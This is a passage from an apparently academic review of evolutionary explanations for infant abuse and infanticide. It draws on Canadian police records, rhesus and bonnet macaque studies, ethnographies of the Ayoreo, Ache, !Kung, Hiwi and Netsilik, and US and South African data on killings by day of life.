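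The size of the difference could help distinguish between the explanations. Suppose an 18-year-old can expect four more children and a 25-year-old three, and that rearing a newborn would reduce each woman's number by an eighth. The younger woman would do better to give up a baby if her care raised its chance of survival by less than 0.5, and the older woman if hers raised it by less than 0.375. Their best choices would differ only for babies between those two values. If the rate of killing fell very steeply between the teens and the mid-twenties, such a small change in future births would be unlikely to explain the whole drop, and poverty or concealment would be a better candidate.

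Police records also leave out killings that are mistaken for accidents or natural deaths. Genetic mothers had tried to deny the offence in 81 per cent of the cases involving them. If investigators are quicker to suspect a teenager than a married woman of 35, the records will exaggerate the effect of youth. Ontario has reduced this risk since 1997 by having an independent committee review every death of a child under two.

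Some of the killings do not fit a strategy of saving resources for later children. Eleven per cent of the mothers killed themselves, and 37 per cent were reported to be suicidal. Harris and colleagues expected serious mental illness to be most common among mothers who killed older children, because natural selection should act most strongly against abandoning them. The suicide figures cover victims of all ages up to 11, so they do not measure how often despair leads a mother to kill a newborn.

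The Canadian evidence is therefore compatible with terminal investment but gives little reason to prefer it to the alternatives. It also concerns a very rare act, and ordinary care could change differently with a mother's age. Histories of women's successive births, such as those from the Ayoreo of Bolivia, allow a closer comparison, between each woman and her younger self.

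## Macaque colonies: abuse, rejection and cross-fostering

Researchers studying large captive groups of rhesus macaques can watch the same female rear one infant after another, record abuse that the infant survives, and exchange newborns between mothers. Police records, by contrast, are opened after a death and contain little about how a mother treated her other children. Most of the macaque research comes from the Yerkes (now Emory) National Primate Research Center in the US state of Georgia.

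### Abuse and rejection

McCormack, Sanchez and colleagues (2006), in *Maternal Care Patterns and Behavioral Development of Rhesus Macaque Abused Infants*, counted six kinds of act as physical abuse. A mother may drag her infant by the tail or leg, crush it against the ground with both hands, throw it a short distance, or step or sit on it. She may also pin it down and pull out its hair, or carry it away from her body so that it cannot cling. Each act lasts only a few seconds, but some infants suffer serious injuries or die.

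Rejection is milder than abuse and far more common. Most mothers never abuse their infants, but rejection is part of ordinary weaning conflict. The mother holds the infant off with an arm, blocks her chest or twists away to stop it clinging or nursing. This often fails. Maestripieri found that during one mating season at Yerkes, only 58 per cent of rejections kept the infant away for more than a minute.

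The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Determinants of Infant Abuse and Neglect In Group-Living Macaques* reports that captive rhesus and pigtail macaque mothers abused 5 to 10 per cent of the infants born each year and abandoned 1 to 3 per cent shortly after birth. Mothers who abandoned an infant were young and did so only once, typically with their first. Most abusive mothers abused later infants too, and abuse ran in families, but abandonment did not.

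McCormack and colleagues compared ten mothers known to have abused earlier infants with ten who had not. All ten mothers with a history of abuse abused their new infants, and none of the others did. Abuse was most frequent in the first month and had stopped by the fourth. The abusive mothers averaged 22 abusive acts each over 16 hours of observation in the first three months, but individual rates ranged from about one every three hours to more than six an hour. They also rejected their infants about four times as often as the other mothers throughout the first six months.

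### Controlling mothers

Abusive mothers still care for their infants. Those in the 2006 study cradled and groomed them about as much as other mothers did, and in the first three months they held them against the chest 54 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others. Earlier studies had described abusive mothers as controlling as well as rejecting, because they often stopped an infant from leaving by pulling its leg or tail. Whether she pulls her infant back or pushes it away, the mother decides when contact starts and ends.

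McCormack and colleagues found no difference in how often the two groups restrained their infants. They suggest their method may explain this, because they counted restraints per hour, while earlier researchers also adjusted for how active the infant was. That adjustment could matter because abused infants tried to leave their mothers less often. If two mothers restrain their infants equally often, the one whose infant tries to leave less often is stopping a larger share of its attempts.

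Anxiety is the usual explanation for the controlling style. A nervous mother may keep her infant close because she sees threats, and handle it roughly because she is agitated. Earlier studies found more signs of anxiety, such as scratching and yawning, in abusive mothers. The 2006 study found no clear difference when it compared these signs directly, although a broader statistical analysis grouped anxiety with rejection.

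### The cross-fostering study

Abuse that runs in families could pass from mother to daughter through genes, conditions in the womb or the daughter's upbringing. Cross-fostering, which moves newborns between mothers, can separate the effects of upbringing from those of the other two. Science News' *Mother Knows Worst* describes a 2005 study in which Dario Maestripieri used this method. The researchers exchanged some female infants soon after birth and left others with their own mothers. They followed 31 females to adulthood and watched each for three to four months after she first gave birth.

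| Daughters who abused their first infant | Reared by an abusive mother | Reared by a non-abusive mother |
|---|---|---|
| Born to an abusive mother | 5 of 8 | 0 of 6 |
| Born to a non-abusive mother | 4 of 8 | 0 of 9 |

Each row compares daughters with the same kind of birth mother, so a difference within a row suggests an effect of rearing. If rearing had no effect, each row would show a split this uneven by chance about 3 per cent of the time, and both rows would do so together less than once in a thousand times. The groups are small, but the results are good evidence that being reared by an abusive mother makes a daughter more likely to become abusive.

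The study provides much weaker evidence about inheritance. The rates of five in eight and four in eight are almost the same, but groups this small would reveal only a very large difference. None of the six daughters whom non-abusive mothers adopted from abusive ones became abusive, but that would happen about 12 per cent of the time even if the true rate were three in ten. The groups are therefore too small to support Maestripieri's conclusion that early abuse outweighs any inherited trait, such as an anxious temperament.

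"Rearing" also covers more than abuse. An adopted infant grows up among her foster mother's relatives, shares that mother's place in the group, and experiences her frequent rejections. Any of these could affect how the adopted infant later treats her own young.

Seven of the 16 females reared by abusive mothers did not abuse their first infant, but every female who did had been reared by an abusive mother. Human figures also differ depending on whether researchers start with maltreated children or with abusive parents. Maestripieri (2011), in *Mechanisms underlying the intergenerational transmission of infant abuse in nonhuman primates*, estimates that 20 to 30 per cent of maltreated children become abusive parents, whereas 70 per cent of abusive parents report that they were maltreated as children. The primatologist William Mason told Science News that monkeys' social behaviour is seldom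 closely analogous to people's, but the psychologist Seth Pollak thought the macaque study made a strong case for animal models of child abuse.

### How abuse might pass to daughters

A daughter may learn abuse by experiencing it or by watching her mother with younger siblings. The form of abuse tends to differ between families, which would be expected if daughters copied particular acts, but inherited differences in temperament might produce the same pattern.

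Early treatment may also change the brain's use of serotonin, a signalling chemical that affects mood and impulse control. Maestripieri and his colleagues measured 5-HIAA, a breakdown product of serotonin, in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. Infants whose mothers often rejected them had lower levels, including infants reared by foster mothers. Among abused females, those who became abusive had lower levels than those who did not. Low serotonin activity was associated with anxiety and impulsive aggression, so it could plausibly link an infant's treatment to her later behaviour. The evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not test whether raising serotonin reduced abuse.

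Stress hormones are another candidate. When researchers injected infants with a hormone that triggers the stress response, abused infants produced more cortisol, the main stress hormone, than others. Early abuse affected stress hormones more in animals with a short version of the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. Abusive mothers were more likely to carry that version. *Variation in the serotonin transporter genotype is associated with maternal restraint*, based on 125 mothers and infants in California, links the same gene to how often mothers restrain and reject their young. Genes may therefore contribute to abuse, even though the cross-fostering study found no clear sign that they do.

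### Later cross-fostering at Emory

A later project randomly assigned newborns to foster mothers with or without a history of both abusing and rejecting infants. McCormack, Howell and colleagues (2022), in *The developmental consequences of early adverse care on infant macaques*, followed 22 infants with maltreating foster mothers and 20 with competent ones. Over the first six months, the maltreated infants were more easily upset and had more cortisol in their blood and hair. They grew as well as the others, so poor nutrition is an unlikely explanation. The researchers also found a few effects of the birth mother, which suggests that some traits were inherited.

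Maltreated animals' everyday cortisol levels eventually returned to normal, but this did not mean that the animals had fully recovered. McCormack, Bramlett and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Effects of Adverse Maternal Care on Hypothalamic–Pituitary–Adrenal (HPA) Axis Function*, found that only maltreated females still had raised levels at 12 months, and neither sex did by 18 months. Greater emotional reactivity and anxiety continued into adolescence. *Long-Term Alterations of Glucocorticoid Receptor Expression and CD4+ T Cells* reports changes in immune cells and stress-hormone receptors in adolescents from the same project.

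For the animals' welfare, the researchers excluded females with a history of severe maltreatment, and no infant needed veterinary treatment. The results concern the infants' own development, not whether abused daughters become abusive mothers, which the 2005 study tested. The 2025 study had only eight maltreated females, half as many as in 2005.

### Mothers who cannot predict their food

Cross-fostering shows the effects of having a different mother. The psychologist Leonard Rosenblum and his colleagues instead changed mothers' living conditions. They worked with bonnet macaques, a species from southern India, and made food unpredictable without making it scarce.

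*Elevated cerebrospinal fluid 5-hydroxyindoleacetic acid in macaques following early life stress* describes the standard procedure. Five to seven mothers lived in a pen with their infants, who were at least two months old. For two weeks the mothers could pick food up from the floor, and for the next two they had to reach through holes in a cart and dig for it in wood chips. These conditions alternated for 16 weeks. The mothers kept their weight and the infants gained weight normally, so hunger cannot explain the results.

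Infants reared in this way were more anxious and aggressive, clung to their mothers more, threw more tantrums and explored less, according to *Early life adversity shapes neural circuit function during sensitive postnatal developmental periods*. The review lists similar effects in infants of abusive rhesus mothers. Infants whose mothers have food and are not known to be abusive can therefore develop many of the same problems.

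The usual explanation is that mothers became less attentive because they had to dig for food and didn't know what to expect. *Neurobiology of Maternal Stress* describes a kind of emotional separation between mother and infant, and reports that the mother's social rank mattered most when food was unpredictable. But *Early life stress and macaque amygdala hypertrophy* says only that the conditions "putatively" kept mothers from attending to their infants. The change in the infants is better established than the change in maternal care that is supposed to have caused it.

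If mothers did become less attentive, they may have been responding to unpredictable food as a sign of hard times, which would be conditional care in the evolutionary sense. It is at least as likely that they had less attention to spare while competing for food at a cart, which would make the change a by-product of foraging. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to check whether mothers remained less attentive during the fortnights when food was easy to get and nothing kept them from their infants.

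Later papers often reuse the same animals, so their agreement is not independent replication. *Maternal hypothalamic-pituitary-adrenal axis response to foraging uncertainty*, for example, reanalyses 24 pairs from earlier reports. It compares two pens of mothers after the foraging procedure with two other pens before it, so differences between the pens could be mistaken for effects of the procedure. The mothers' hormonal stress system showed no change, but a stress-related signalling chemical in their brains had become more active.

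The serotonin results also conflict with those from rhesus macaques. Bonnet macaques reared under unpredictable conditions had raised levels of the serotonin metabolite 5-HIAA, while rejected rhesus infants had low levels. Species, age or the type of stress may explain the difference, but low 5-HIAA cannot be a general sign of poor early care.

### Is abuse a strategy?

Rejection is more plausibly an evolved strategy than abuse is. Maestripieri cites four studies in which rhesus mothers who rejected their infants more often were more likely to conceive in the next mating season. In an invented example, frequent rejection raises a mother's chance of bearing an infant next year from 0.6 to 0.8, and that infant would have a 0.7 chance of surviving. She gains 0.14 surviving offspring on average, so rejection benefits her if it lowers her present infant's chance of survival by less than 0.14.

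The studies did not measure both sides of that trade-off over mothers' lifetimes. Mothers in good condition may conceive sooner regardless of how much they reject their infants, and may reject them more because the infants are strong enough to cope. Still, the association between rejection and earlier conception is what the theory predicts, and it holds for rejection in the first months as well as at mating time. Abusive mothers reject their infants often, so they might also conceive sooner.

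Even so, that would explain only why these mothers reject their infants, not why they abuse them. Dragging or crushing an infant doesn't save a mother any milk. She still nurses and carries it, so she bears most of the burden of rearing it, but she makes it more likely to be injured or die. If its prospects were too poor to justify care, she would do better to abandon it at birth.

Abusive mothers do not seem to select infants with poor prospects. Maestripieri reports that an infant's sex, birth order and health do not affect its chance of being abused. Abusive mothers mistreat most or all of their infants, and they treat adopted infants much like their own. If abuse were a strategy of conditional care, it should depend more on the infant and the circumstances of its birth. Abuse looks more like a breakdown of maternal care, although only the mothers' lifetime breeding records could settle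 the question.

Breakdowns in maternal care can recur for generations even when they reduce a mother's reproductive success. If daughters become abusive mainly because of their upbringing, selection has little genetic variation to act on, and abuse will continue in a family as long as enough abused daughters survive to breed.

Abandonment at birth fits the theory better because the mothers who abandoned their infants were young, but inexperience could also explain it. Studying females who first give birth late would help separate the two explanations, because these females lack experience but have fewer births ahead of them.

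### What captivity adds

Captivity can damage maternal behaviour. The psychologist Harry Harlow and his collaborators first documented infant abuse among rhesus mothers who had grown up deprived of social contact. Colonies have often removed rejected or abused infants and raised them in nurseries. *Nursery- vs. Mother-Reared Baboons* describes nursery rearing as the largest risk factor for abnormal behaviour in many macaque studies.

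The abusive mothers at Yerkes lived in large family groups and had not grown up in isolation. Apart from their treatment of infants, they behaved normally towards other monkeys. McCormack and colleagues add that Maestripieri has seen abuse among free-ranging rhesus macaques, and that it occurs in other primates. They conclude that the abuse is not a by-product of a particular captive environment.

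Those sightings show that abuse can occur outside a compound, but not that it is as common there. At Yerkes, between 18 and 49 adult females, with their young and a few males, shared an enclosure 38 metres square. A mother could not easily move away from rivals, and abuse is associated with social stress. Captivity may also keep abuse going, because an injured infant is more likely to survive with regular food and no predators, and a surviving daughter may become abusive herself.

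*Evidence of organized but not disorganized attachment in wild Western chimpanzee offspring* offers a partial comparison. It reports no disorganised attachment, a confused response to a carer that researchers associate with frightening or abusive treatment in human children. This suggests that such treatment was rare among the chimpanzees, but infants who received it might have died before anyone could study them.

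The frequency of abuse at Yerkes is another reason to think that abuse is less common in the wild. Even the least abusive mother there committed an abusive act about once every three hours in the first months, so anyone observing her would soon have seen one. If 5 to 10 per cent of wild mothers behaved like this, observers should have reported mothers deliberately injuring their infants during the many thousands of hours that Hrdy mentions. Those hours covered many species and infants of all ages, so they do not give a rate for rhesus macaques. Researchers would need to follow wild rhesus mothers from the day they give birth, as observers did at Yerkes, to estimate that rate.

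## Ethnographic reports: who kills newborns and the reasons given

Unlike researchers who study macaques, anthropologists can ask a mother why she gave up her infant. Most reports of infanticide come from small societies without contraception or safe abortion. Where custom permits the killing, it nearly always happens within a day or two of birth, according to Brewis in *Anthropological Perspectives on Infanticide*. People usually give a reason for it, and researchers have used these reasons to test whether parents withdraw care in the circumstances that evolutionary theory predicts.

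### Coding reports from 60 societies

The Human Relations Area Files are an archive of ethnographies, accounts of particular peoples by anthropologists, missionaries and travellers. Indexers have labelled each paragraph with subject codes, one of which covers abortion and infanticide. To compare societies, a researcher looks up that code for each society, notes whether any author mentions infanticide and in what circumstances, and tallies the results.

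In *A Sociobiological Analysis of Human Infanticide* (1984), the psychologists Daly and Wilson examined ethnographic reports from a standard sample of 60 societies. Each society came from a different culture area, to avoid counting neighbours with shared customs several times. The reports mentioned infanticide in 39 of the societies and described the circumstances in 35. Daly and Wilson listed 112 circumstances, counting each once per society, and asked whether each would affect how much a parent could gain by rearing the child.

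| Class | Number | Circumstances included |
|---|---|---|
| Doubtful or wrong paternity | 20 | Adultery (15 societies), a father from another tribe |
| Poor infant quality | 21 | Deformity or serious illness |
| Bad timing or lack of support | 56 | Twins (14 societies), an unmarried mother (14), a birth too soon after the last |
| None of these | 15 | Among others, the killing of girls because of their sex |

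Bad timing is one reason given for killing newborns, and a case from the Yanomami of the Amazon is typical. Quillette's *Burying a Child* (2018) quotes the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon on a woman called Bahimi, who killed her newborn son because he would have competed for milk with a boy she was still nursing. She wept as she said she had no choice.

Doubtful paternity is harder to explain as a mother's reason for killing a newborn, because she is as closely related to a child conceived in adultery as to any of her others. Her husband is not related to the child, however, and she may lose his help if she keeps it, so for her these cases are mostly about lack of support.

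Of the 112 circumstances, 97 (87 per cent) fit the theory. This is limited support, because the classes are broad enough to include almost any practical reason for not wanting a baby. Some circumstances could also be classified differently. If people killed twins out of fear, and unmarried mothers killed to avoid disgrace, 43 circumstances would fall outside the theory instead of 15. Better evidence for the theory is that, apart from the killing of girls, ethnographers seldom describe parents in a settled marriage killing a healthy baby who was not born too soon after a sibling.

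The count also gives every circumstance the same weight, however often it arises. According to Quillette, the Beng, a farming people of West Africa, once drowned any baby born with a tooth and killed infants who walked or talked before their first tooth came through, because they believed such a child foretold an elder's death. Few babies are born with teeth, so the custom can't have caused many deaths. It would still count as much as short birth intervals, which are a common risk for mothers without contraception.

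Brewis cites an earlier coding of the same archive by Whiting and colleagues (1977), in which the most common reasons were illegitimacy, physical defects and family planning. The similar result is some evidence that the coding is reliable, but not that the reports are accurate, since both teams used the same archive.

### Birth histories from the Ayoreo

Researchers need the birth histories of individual women to learn which mothers give up which infants, because a tally of societies lacks that detail. Paul Bugos and Lorraine McCarthy collected such histories among the Ayoreo of Bolivia and Paraguay, and published the results in *Ayoreo Infanticide* (1984). They lived with the Ayoreo for six months before interviewing women. Of the 141 births in these histories, 54 (38 per cent) ended in infanticide.

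Ayoreo women gave birth with only other women present. If the mother did not want the baby, the women buried it immediately. A young woman usually had several short relationships before she settled with a husband, and babies from this period were at the greatest risk. The proportion of newborns killed was highest among the youngest mothers and fell steeply with age. Some women who had buried several newborns later reared several children with a steady husband.

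These histories make it unlikely that the killings came from a lasting defect in the mother, since the same woman could bury one baby and care well for the next. They are weaker evidence for terminal investment, because age and partnership changed together. Suppose that, at any age, women without a steady partner kill 60 per cent of their newborns and women with one kill 15 per cent. If 80 per cent of births to teenagers but only 10 per cent of births to women over 30 are to mothers without a steady partner, teenagers will kill 51 per cent of their newborns and the older women about 20 per cent. The rate is less than half as high among the older women, even though age itself has no effect.

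To separate the effect of age from that of having a steady partner, researchers would have to compare women of different ages who all had a partner, or who all lacked one. With only 54 killings, some of these groups would be very small. The Ayoreo evidence is therefore stronger for the idea that mothers respond to the prospect of help than for the idea that they respond to the number of births they have left.

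The histories also don't show that selection shaped this response specifically. Ordinary reasoning, along with a custom that permits the choice, may lead a woman who foresees a hard year alone with a baby to decide not to raise it.

### Ache bands and the killing of orphans

Among the Ache, hunter-gatherers of Paraguay, people other than the mother often influenced the decision to kill a newborn. *Ache Life History* (1996), by Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado, describes one such birth in a passage reproduced by Quillette. The baby was small and had almost no hair, which the Ache disliked. The mother's new husband had walked off with his bow when her labour began. No woman offered to hold the baby, and no man came forward to cut the cord. A man named Kuchingi then told them to bury it, saying it was defective and had no father, and warned the mother that her husband would leave her if she kept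 it. She said nothing while an old woman dug the grave, and women cried as the band walked on.

Kuchingi had lost a brother in a similar way. Others told his mother that she would not have enough milk for both boys and must feed the older one, and she killed the newborn.

Among the Ache, 14 per cent of boys and 23 per cent of girls died by homicide before the age of 10, according to Hill and Hurtado's figures for the period before the Ache left the forest and settled on reservations, cited in *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* (Kimbrough, Myers and Robson, 2021). Infanticide and homicide were the most common cause of death among nursing infants.

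Some of the victims were orphans, whom the Ache might kill and bury with a dead adult. Killing an orphan is not a withdrawal of parental care, because it is done by surviving adults, who are usually less closely related to the child than a parent, and many of whom are not related at all. Ache hunters shared meat throughout the band, so a child without parents ate food that other families could have used. Kimbrough and colleagues point out that the interests of the band's elders could therefore differ from the mother's.

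They go further and propose that elders in early human bands killed the babies of violent men, and that this made later generations less aggressive. They admit that the evidence is largely circumstantial, and suggest testing the idea by looking for genes linked to aggression in ancient skeletons. If the idea is right, these genes should be more common in infants than in adults.

Who made the decision matters for interpreting the Ache figures. When a husband threatens to leave or the band refuses to help, a mother may do best to give up a baby she would otherwise have kept. Her care is then conditional, but other people have created the conditions. When the band kills a child against its mother's wishes, the death is not evidence about the limits of her care.

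### Low reported rates among the !Kung

Reported rates among the !Kung of southern Africa are far lower. The demographer Nancy Howell found six infanticides in about 500 births, a little over 1 per cent. The accepted reasons included deformity, twins and a birth too soon after the previous one.

Brewis describes an argument by Nicholas Blurton Jones and Richard Sibly that !Kung mothers used infanticide to space their births. At Howell's rate, infanticide can have contributed very little to the usual four-year gap. Most of the gap must have come from long nursing, which delays the return of ovulation.

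| People | Reported killings | Ages covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ayoreo | 38% of births | Newborns |
| Ache | 14% of boys, 23% of girls | Up to 10 years |
| Hiwi of Venezuela | 3% of boys, 12% of girls | First year |
| !Kung | About 1% of births | Newborns |

The figures are not strictly comparable because they cover different ages, but that cannot explain differences this large. Kimbrough and colleagues repeat an older estimate that modern foragers kill 15 to 50 per cent of their infants. This cannot be true of foragers in general if Howell's figure is even roughly right.

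Hill, Hurtado and Walker (2007), in *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers*, consider why African rates are so low. Violence of all kinds caused about 55 per cent of deaths among the Ache before contact and 30 per cent among the Hiwi, but only 3 to 7 per cent among the !Kung, the Hadza of Tanzania and the Agta of the Philippines. Colonial governments may have suppressed fighting between African groups before anyone collected data. But killings within groups, including infanticide, were also much rarer there, which Hill and colleagues take as a sign of real cultural differences. Women who gave birth alone could also have concealed some killings from Howell. Hardship alone still does not predict the rates well, since all of these peoples had high child mortality.

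### Twins as a test

Twin infanticide can be used to compare material and cultural explanations for killing newborns. The material explanation is that a mother kills a twin because she cannot nurse and carry two babies. Gary Granzberg (1973) tested this across societies and found that twin infanticide was more common where mothers had heavy workloads and little help. Another explanation is cultural: twins are a problem because they do not fit a society's ideas about people and kinship. *Comparative constitution of twinship* (Stewart 2000) treats killing twins as the most extreme of several ways to remove this anomaly.

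Whether people kill one twin or both helps to distinguish these explanations. A mother who cannot rear two babies would do best to keep the stronger one, so a shortage of milk for two cannot by itself explain killing both unless neither was likely to live. Brewis mentions the Bimin-Kuskusmin of New Guinea, who killed one twin. Quillette quotes the missionary Wilfrid Grubb, who wrote that the Lengua of Paraguay generally killed both.

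The reasons people gave do not fit this pattern neatly. The Bimin-Kuskusmin gave a cultural reason, that twins were not properly human, but they killed only one twin, as the material view predicts. The Lengua said twins were unlucky. Grubb thought this belief had a basis in fact, because two babies were such a burden to a woman who was always on the move. A belief may persist partly because it leads to a choice that helps the mother, even if nobody who holds it thinks in those terms, though it may also lead to the loss of a healthy child.

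Helen Ball and Catherine Hill argued in *Reevaluating "Twin Infanticide"* (1996) that twins often died for the same reasons as single babies and should not be treated as a separate category. Twins tend to be born early and small, so a parent who gives one up may be reacting to its weakness. An association between twin infanticide and overworked mothers doesn't by itself show whether parents were responding to the number of babies or to their condition.

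More recently, Fenske and Wang used data from 23 African countries, in which about a quarter of births were to ethnic groups that had once killed twins. Twins in those groups are now no more likely to die than other twins in the data, which Fenske and Wang interpret as a rapid change in social norms. The finding is strong evidence against a fixed aversion to twins, but not against the material explanation. Better food and medical care would also make it easier to rear two babies. Any mistakes in the old records of which groups killed twins would also tend to hide a remaining difference.

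### The killing of girls

The killing of daughters is harder to explain with evolutionary theory than the killing of twins. Every child has one mother and one father, so if women are scarcer than men, the average woman has more children than the average man. In a population of 100 men and 80 women with 240 children, each woman has three children on average and each man has 2.4. Parents who kill a daughter to make room for a son can therefore expect fewer grandchildren, unless the son brings some other advantage or is likely to have more children than most men.

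Food may be one reason some parents kill daughters. Quillette reports that families in hunting societies often neglect or kill girls if they depend heavily on men for food or are at war. The best-known example is the Netsilik, an Inuit people of Arctic Canada who lived almost entirely on what men hunted and fished. The explorer Knud Rasmussen asked Netsilik parents about 96 births and learned that they had killed 38 girls. Quillette gives this as nearly 40 per cent, which is the share of all births. If about 48 of the babies were girls, the share of girls killed was nearly four-fifths.

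No population could sustain Rasmussen's rate for long. Suppose a woman bears six children, three of them girls, and half of the girls who escape infanticide reach adulthood. Without infanticide she would have 1.5 grown daughters, so parents could kill up to a third of newborn girls before the population began to shrink. If only 36 per cent reached adulthood, the limit would be about 7 per cent. At Rasmussen's rate, a woman would need at least ten children to replace herself, even if every girl her family spared reached adulthood.

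In 1974 Carmel Schrire and William Steiger used this kind of argument to calculate that a lasting rate above about 8 per cent would have led to extinction, and they doubted that the Inuit had killed girls systematically. But the limit depends heavily on the assumed birth and death rates, as the example shows, and M. Chapman later simulated how it changed with fertility. Such models make it very unlikely that Rasmussen's figure was typical over generations, but they don't rule out a rate of 20 or 30 per cent, or a much higher one in a few bad years.

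Counts of Inuit boys and girls are also uncertain. Girls married young, so a visitor who counted a married girl of 14 as a woman and an unmarried boy of 14 as a child would record too few girls among the children. Anthropologists also disagree about the motive. Brewis contrasts Asen Balikci, who described a family decision in which both the mother and the male head had a say, with Milton Freeman, who linked the custom to men's dominance. Hrgović cites Inuit infanticide as a vivid illustration of severe economic pressure, but it is a poor example because the figures and motives are disputed.

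The Hiwi figures are more reliable. Hill and colleagues spent 16 months among the Hiwi between 1985 and 1992 and took birth histories with the help of a bilingual Hiwi speaker. To estimate infant deaths, they used only interviews with people unlikely to have forgotten a baby, such as its parents or their siblings. Their rates correspond to about 19 killings among 155 girls and five among 187 boys, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

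Even these records may be missing some girls. In most populations slightly more boys than girls are born, so records that list 187 boys should list about 178 girls, not 155. The gap could be due to chance, but if relatives left out girls who had died at birth, the true rate of killing was higher.

Another explanation is warfare, which William Divale and the anthropologist Marvin Harris argued led groups to rear fewer girls so that they could raise more fighters. *Infanticide* summarises Divale's survey of more than 600 populations, which found a consistent surplus of boys among children under about 15. The surplus may partly reflect the same errors in judging age that affect the Inuit counts. The argument also relies on a benefit to the group, but a couple who reared their daughters would still have the protection of their neighbours' sons, and the daughters would marry easily because women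 were scarce.

Some researchers suggest instead that killing girls balances the loss of men in war. Evidence from the Hiwi offers little support for this. Between the ages of 10 and 39, Hiwi women were as likely as men to die by violence, and it was only after 40 that many more men than women died this way.

Mildred Dickemann (1979) used social rank to explain the killing of girls. In northern India, women were expected to marry men of equal or higher rank, so daughters of the highest-ranking families had few possible husbands. Their brothers could marry women of lower rank and have many children. Dickemann therefore predicted that the highest-ranking families would kill the most daughters, and found support in British colonial reports of high-ranking Rajput clans that reared almost no daughters. The prediction applies Trivers and Willard's argument about sons and daughters.

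Dowries and family honour could explain why families with plenty of food killed their daughters, which simple scarcity cannot. An unmarried daughter brought disgrace, and a suitable husband was very expensive. British officials were campaigning against infanticide in these clans, so they may have looked less closely for it among the poor. Records showing that the families who killed daughters had more grandchildren as a result would make Dickemann's explanation more convincing.

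### Weaknesses of the record

Few of these reports are eyewitness accounts. Infanticide usually takes place in private, and Brewis notes that parents may not want to talk about it. Grubb was a missionary, the Beng were describing how their people had behaved before colonial rule, and the Ache figures rely on what people later remembered. Informants can exaggerate infanticide among neighbours they dislike, or deny it among their own people once a government has outlawed it. The reports on 21 of the 60 societies don't mention infanticide. It may have been absent there, or nobody may have asked about it.

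Coders cannot add information that the original observers did not collect. In *Killing Children*, Daly and Wilson referred to the "terse and often idealized descriptions" in the Files and used police and coroners' records for analyses that the Files could not support. Dedicated research on childhood in such societies is recent and sparse. In *Bringing Up Children*, Diamond counts only about half a dozen studies devoted to children among peoples who still get much of their food by hunting and gathering.

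Societies, like related species, are not independent of one another. Choosing one society from each culture area only partly solves this problem, because trade, conquest and religion spread customs over long distances.

The reasons people give are also hard to interpret, because one death can have several. The Ache baby with no hair was small, had no acknowledged father and threatened its mother's marriage. A coder could enter that death under all three of Daly and Wilson's main classes. Families may also choose a reason that their neighbours will accept. The Bariba of West Africa judged whether a child was a witch partly by the order in which its teeth appeared. Brewis points out that people may act on such a sign in one case and ignore it in another, and that a woman who gives birth alone has more freedom to decide whether her baby counts as defective. The sign may then be an excuse for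 giving up a child whom the family cannot support.

Most reports also leave out the infants whom parents kept in the same circumstances, as sightings of wild animals do, so we cannot tell how much being fatherless, for instance, increased an Ache infant's risk. Birth histories come closest to filling this gap, and they show that parents often kept their children even where infanticide was common. Ayoreo mothers kept 62 per cent of their newborns, and 88 per cent of Hiwi girls escaped infanticide in their first year.

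## The first days after birth: contact, naming and the decision to keep a child

Where custom permits infanticide, it usually happens very soon after birth. Hrdy favours the explanation that attachment takes time to form. If nursing and close contact create the bond that makes losing a child unbearable, a mother can give up her newborn most easily before these begin.

The rule for rearing an infant or giving it up also favours an early decision. If a mother's care would raise her newborn's chance of surviving by 0.4 but rearing it would mean 0.5 fewer later children, she does better to give it up. If she keeps it and it reaches its first birthday, it needs less care and is more likely to live. Her care might then raise its chance of surviving by 0.6 and mean only 0.3 fewer later children, so she does better to keep it. Selection could therefore have favoured mothers who become attached quickly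 once they begin to nurse.

A peak in killings just after birth would fit this account but not prove it. Secrecy would produce the same peak, because a woman who has hidden her pregnancy cannot hide a baby for long. So would a custom that forbids killing a baby after a certain day.

### Killings by day of life

*Variation in Homicide Risk During Infancy*, a report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, analysed death certificates from 1989 to 1998. Of 3,312 recorded killings of infants under one, 243 (7 per cent) took place on the day of birth. The rate on that day was 222 killings per 100,000 person-years (the total time that all the infants spent at that age), compared with 8.3 for infancy as a whole.

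The risk fell almost at once. Going by the percentages, about 27 babies were killed on the second day and 24 over the next five days combined. If attachment builds through nursing and contact, we would expect a more gradual decline. Secrecy explains the sudden drop better, because 95 per cent of the babies killed on the day of birth had been born outside a hospital, compared with 8 per cent of those killed later.

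Secrecy alone could produce a sharp fall in the rate of killing after the first day. In an invented example, 100 out of a million mothers hide their pregnancies and give birth unattended. Thirty of them kill the baby that day, and relatives or neighbours discover the other 70 babies, who then survive. The rate falls sharply on the second day, although no mother has become more attached to her child.

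In South Africa, killings of young children are similarly concentrated in the first week of life. Abrahams, Mathews and colleagues (2016), in *Gender Differences in Homicide of Neonates, Infants, and Children under 5 y*, used a national sample of mortuaries to estimate that 454 children under five were killed in 2009. About 233 died in their first week and only eight in the rest of their first month. Mothers were the known or suspected killers in all of these cases.

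Abandonment accounted for 85 per cent of the deaths in the first month. The researchers counted every death from abandonment as a homicide because they could not tell which mothers had hoped that someone would find the baby. Most abandoned babies were born at full term, so prematurity was not the usual reason for giving them up, although the researchers had excluded newborns too immature to survive.

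Among the Ayoreo, other women attended the birth, so secrecy cannot explain why infants were buried immediately. The timing is consistent with explanations based on attachment and on the rule for giving up an infant, but custom may also have set it.

Wilson, Klevens and colleagues repeated the American analysis for 2008 to 2017 in *Infant Homicides Within the Context of Safe Haven Laws*. They found 81 killings on the day of birth, about one in 490,000 births. The rate had fallen by two-thirds, to 74 per 100,000 person-years. By 2008 every state had passed a safe haven law, which lets a parent legally hand over a baby, and parents had surrendered an estimated 4,100 babies since the first of these laws took effect in 1999.

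The laws may have saved some newborns, but teenage births also became much rarer between the two periods. Wilson and colleagues found no clear relation between a state's infant homicide rate and the maximum age at which it accepts babies. We can learn little from that comparison about killings on the day of birth, because every state accepts babies that young. Some killings also go unrecorded. *Repeated neonaticide* points out that a baby born in secret has no birth certificate, and nobody reports it missing.

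The danger also persists after weeks of contact. Killings rose to a second, lower peak in the eighth week of life in the earlier American data and in the eleventh week in the later data. The CDC suggests that the eighth-week peak may reflect crying, which normally peaks between six and eight weeks. Some of the killers at this age are fathers or mothers' boyfriends, so the second peak does not measure only mothers' attachment.

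### How the mothers differ

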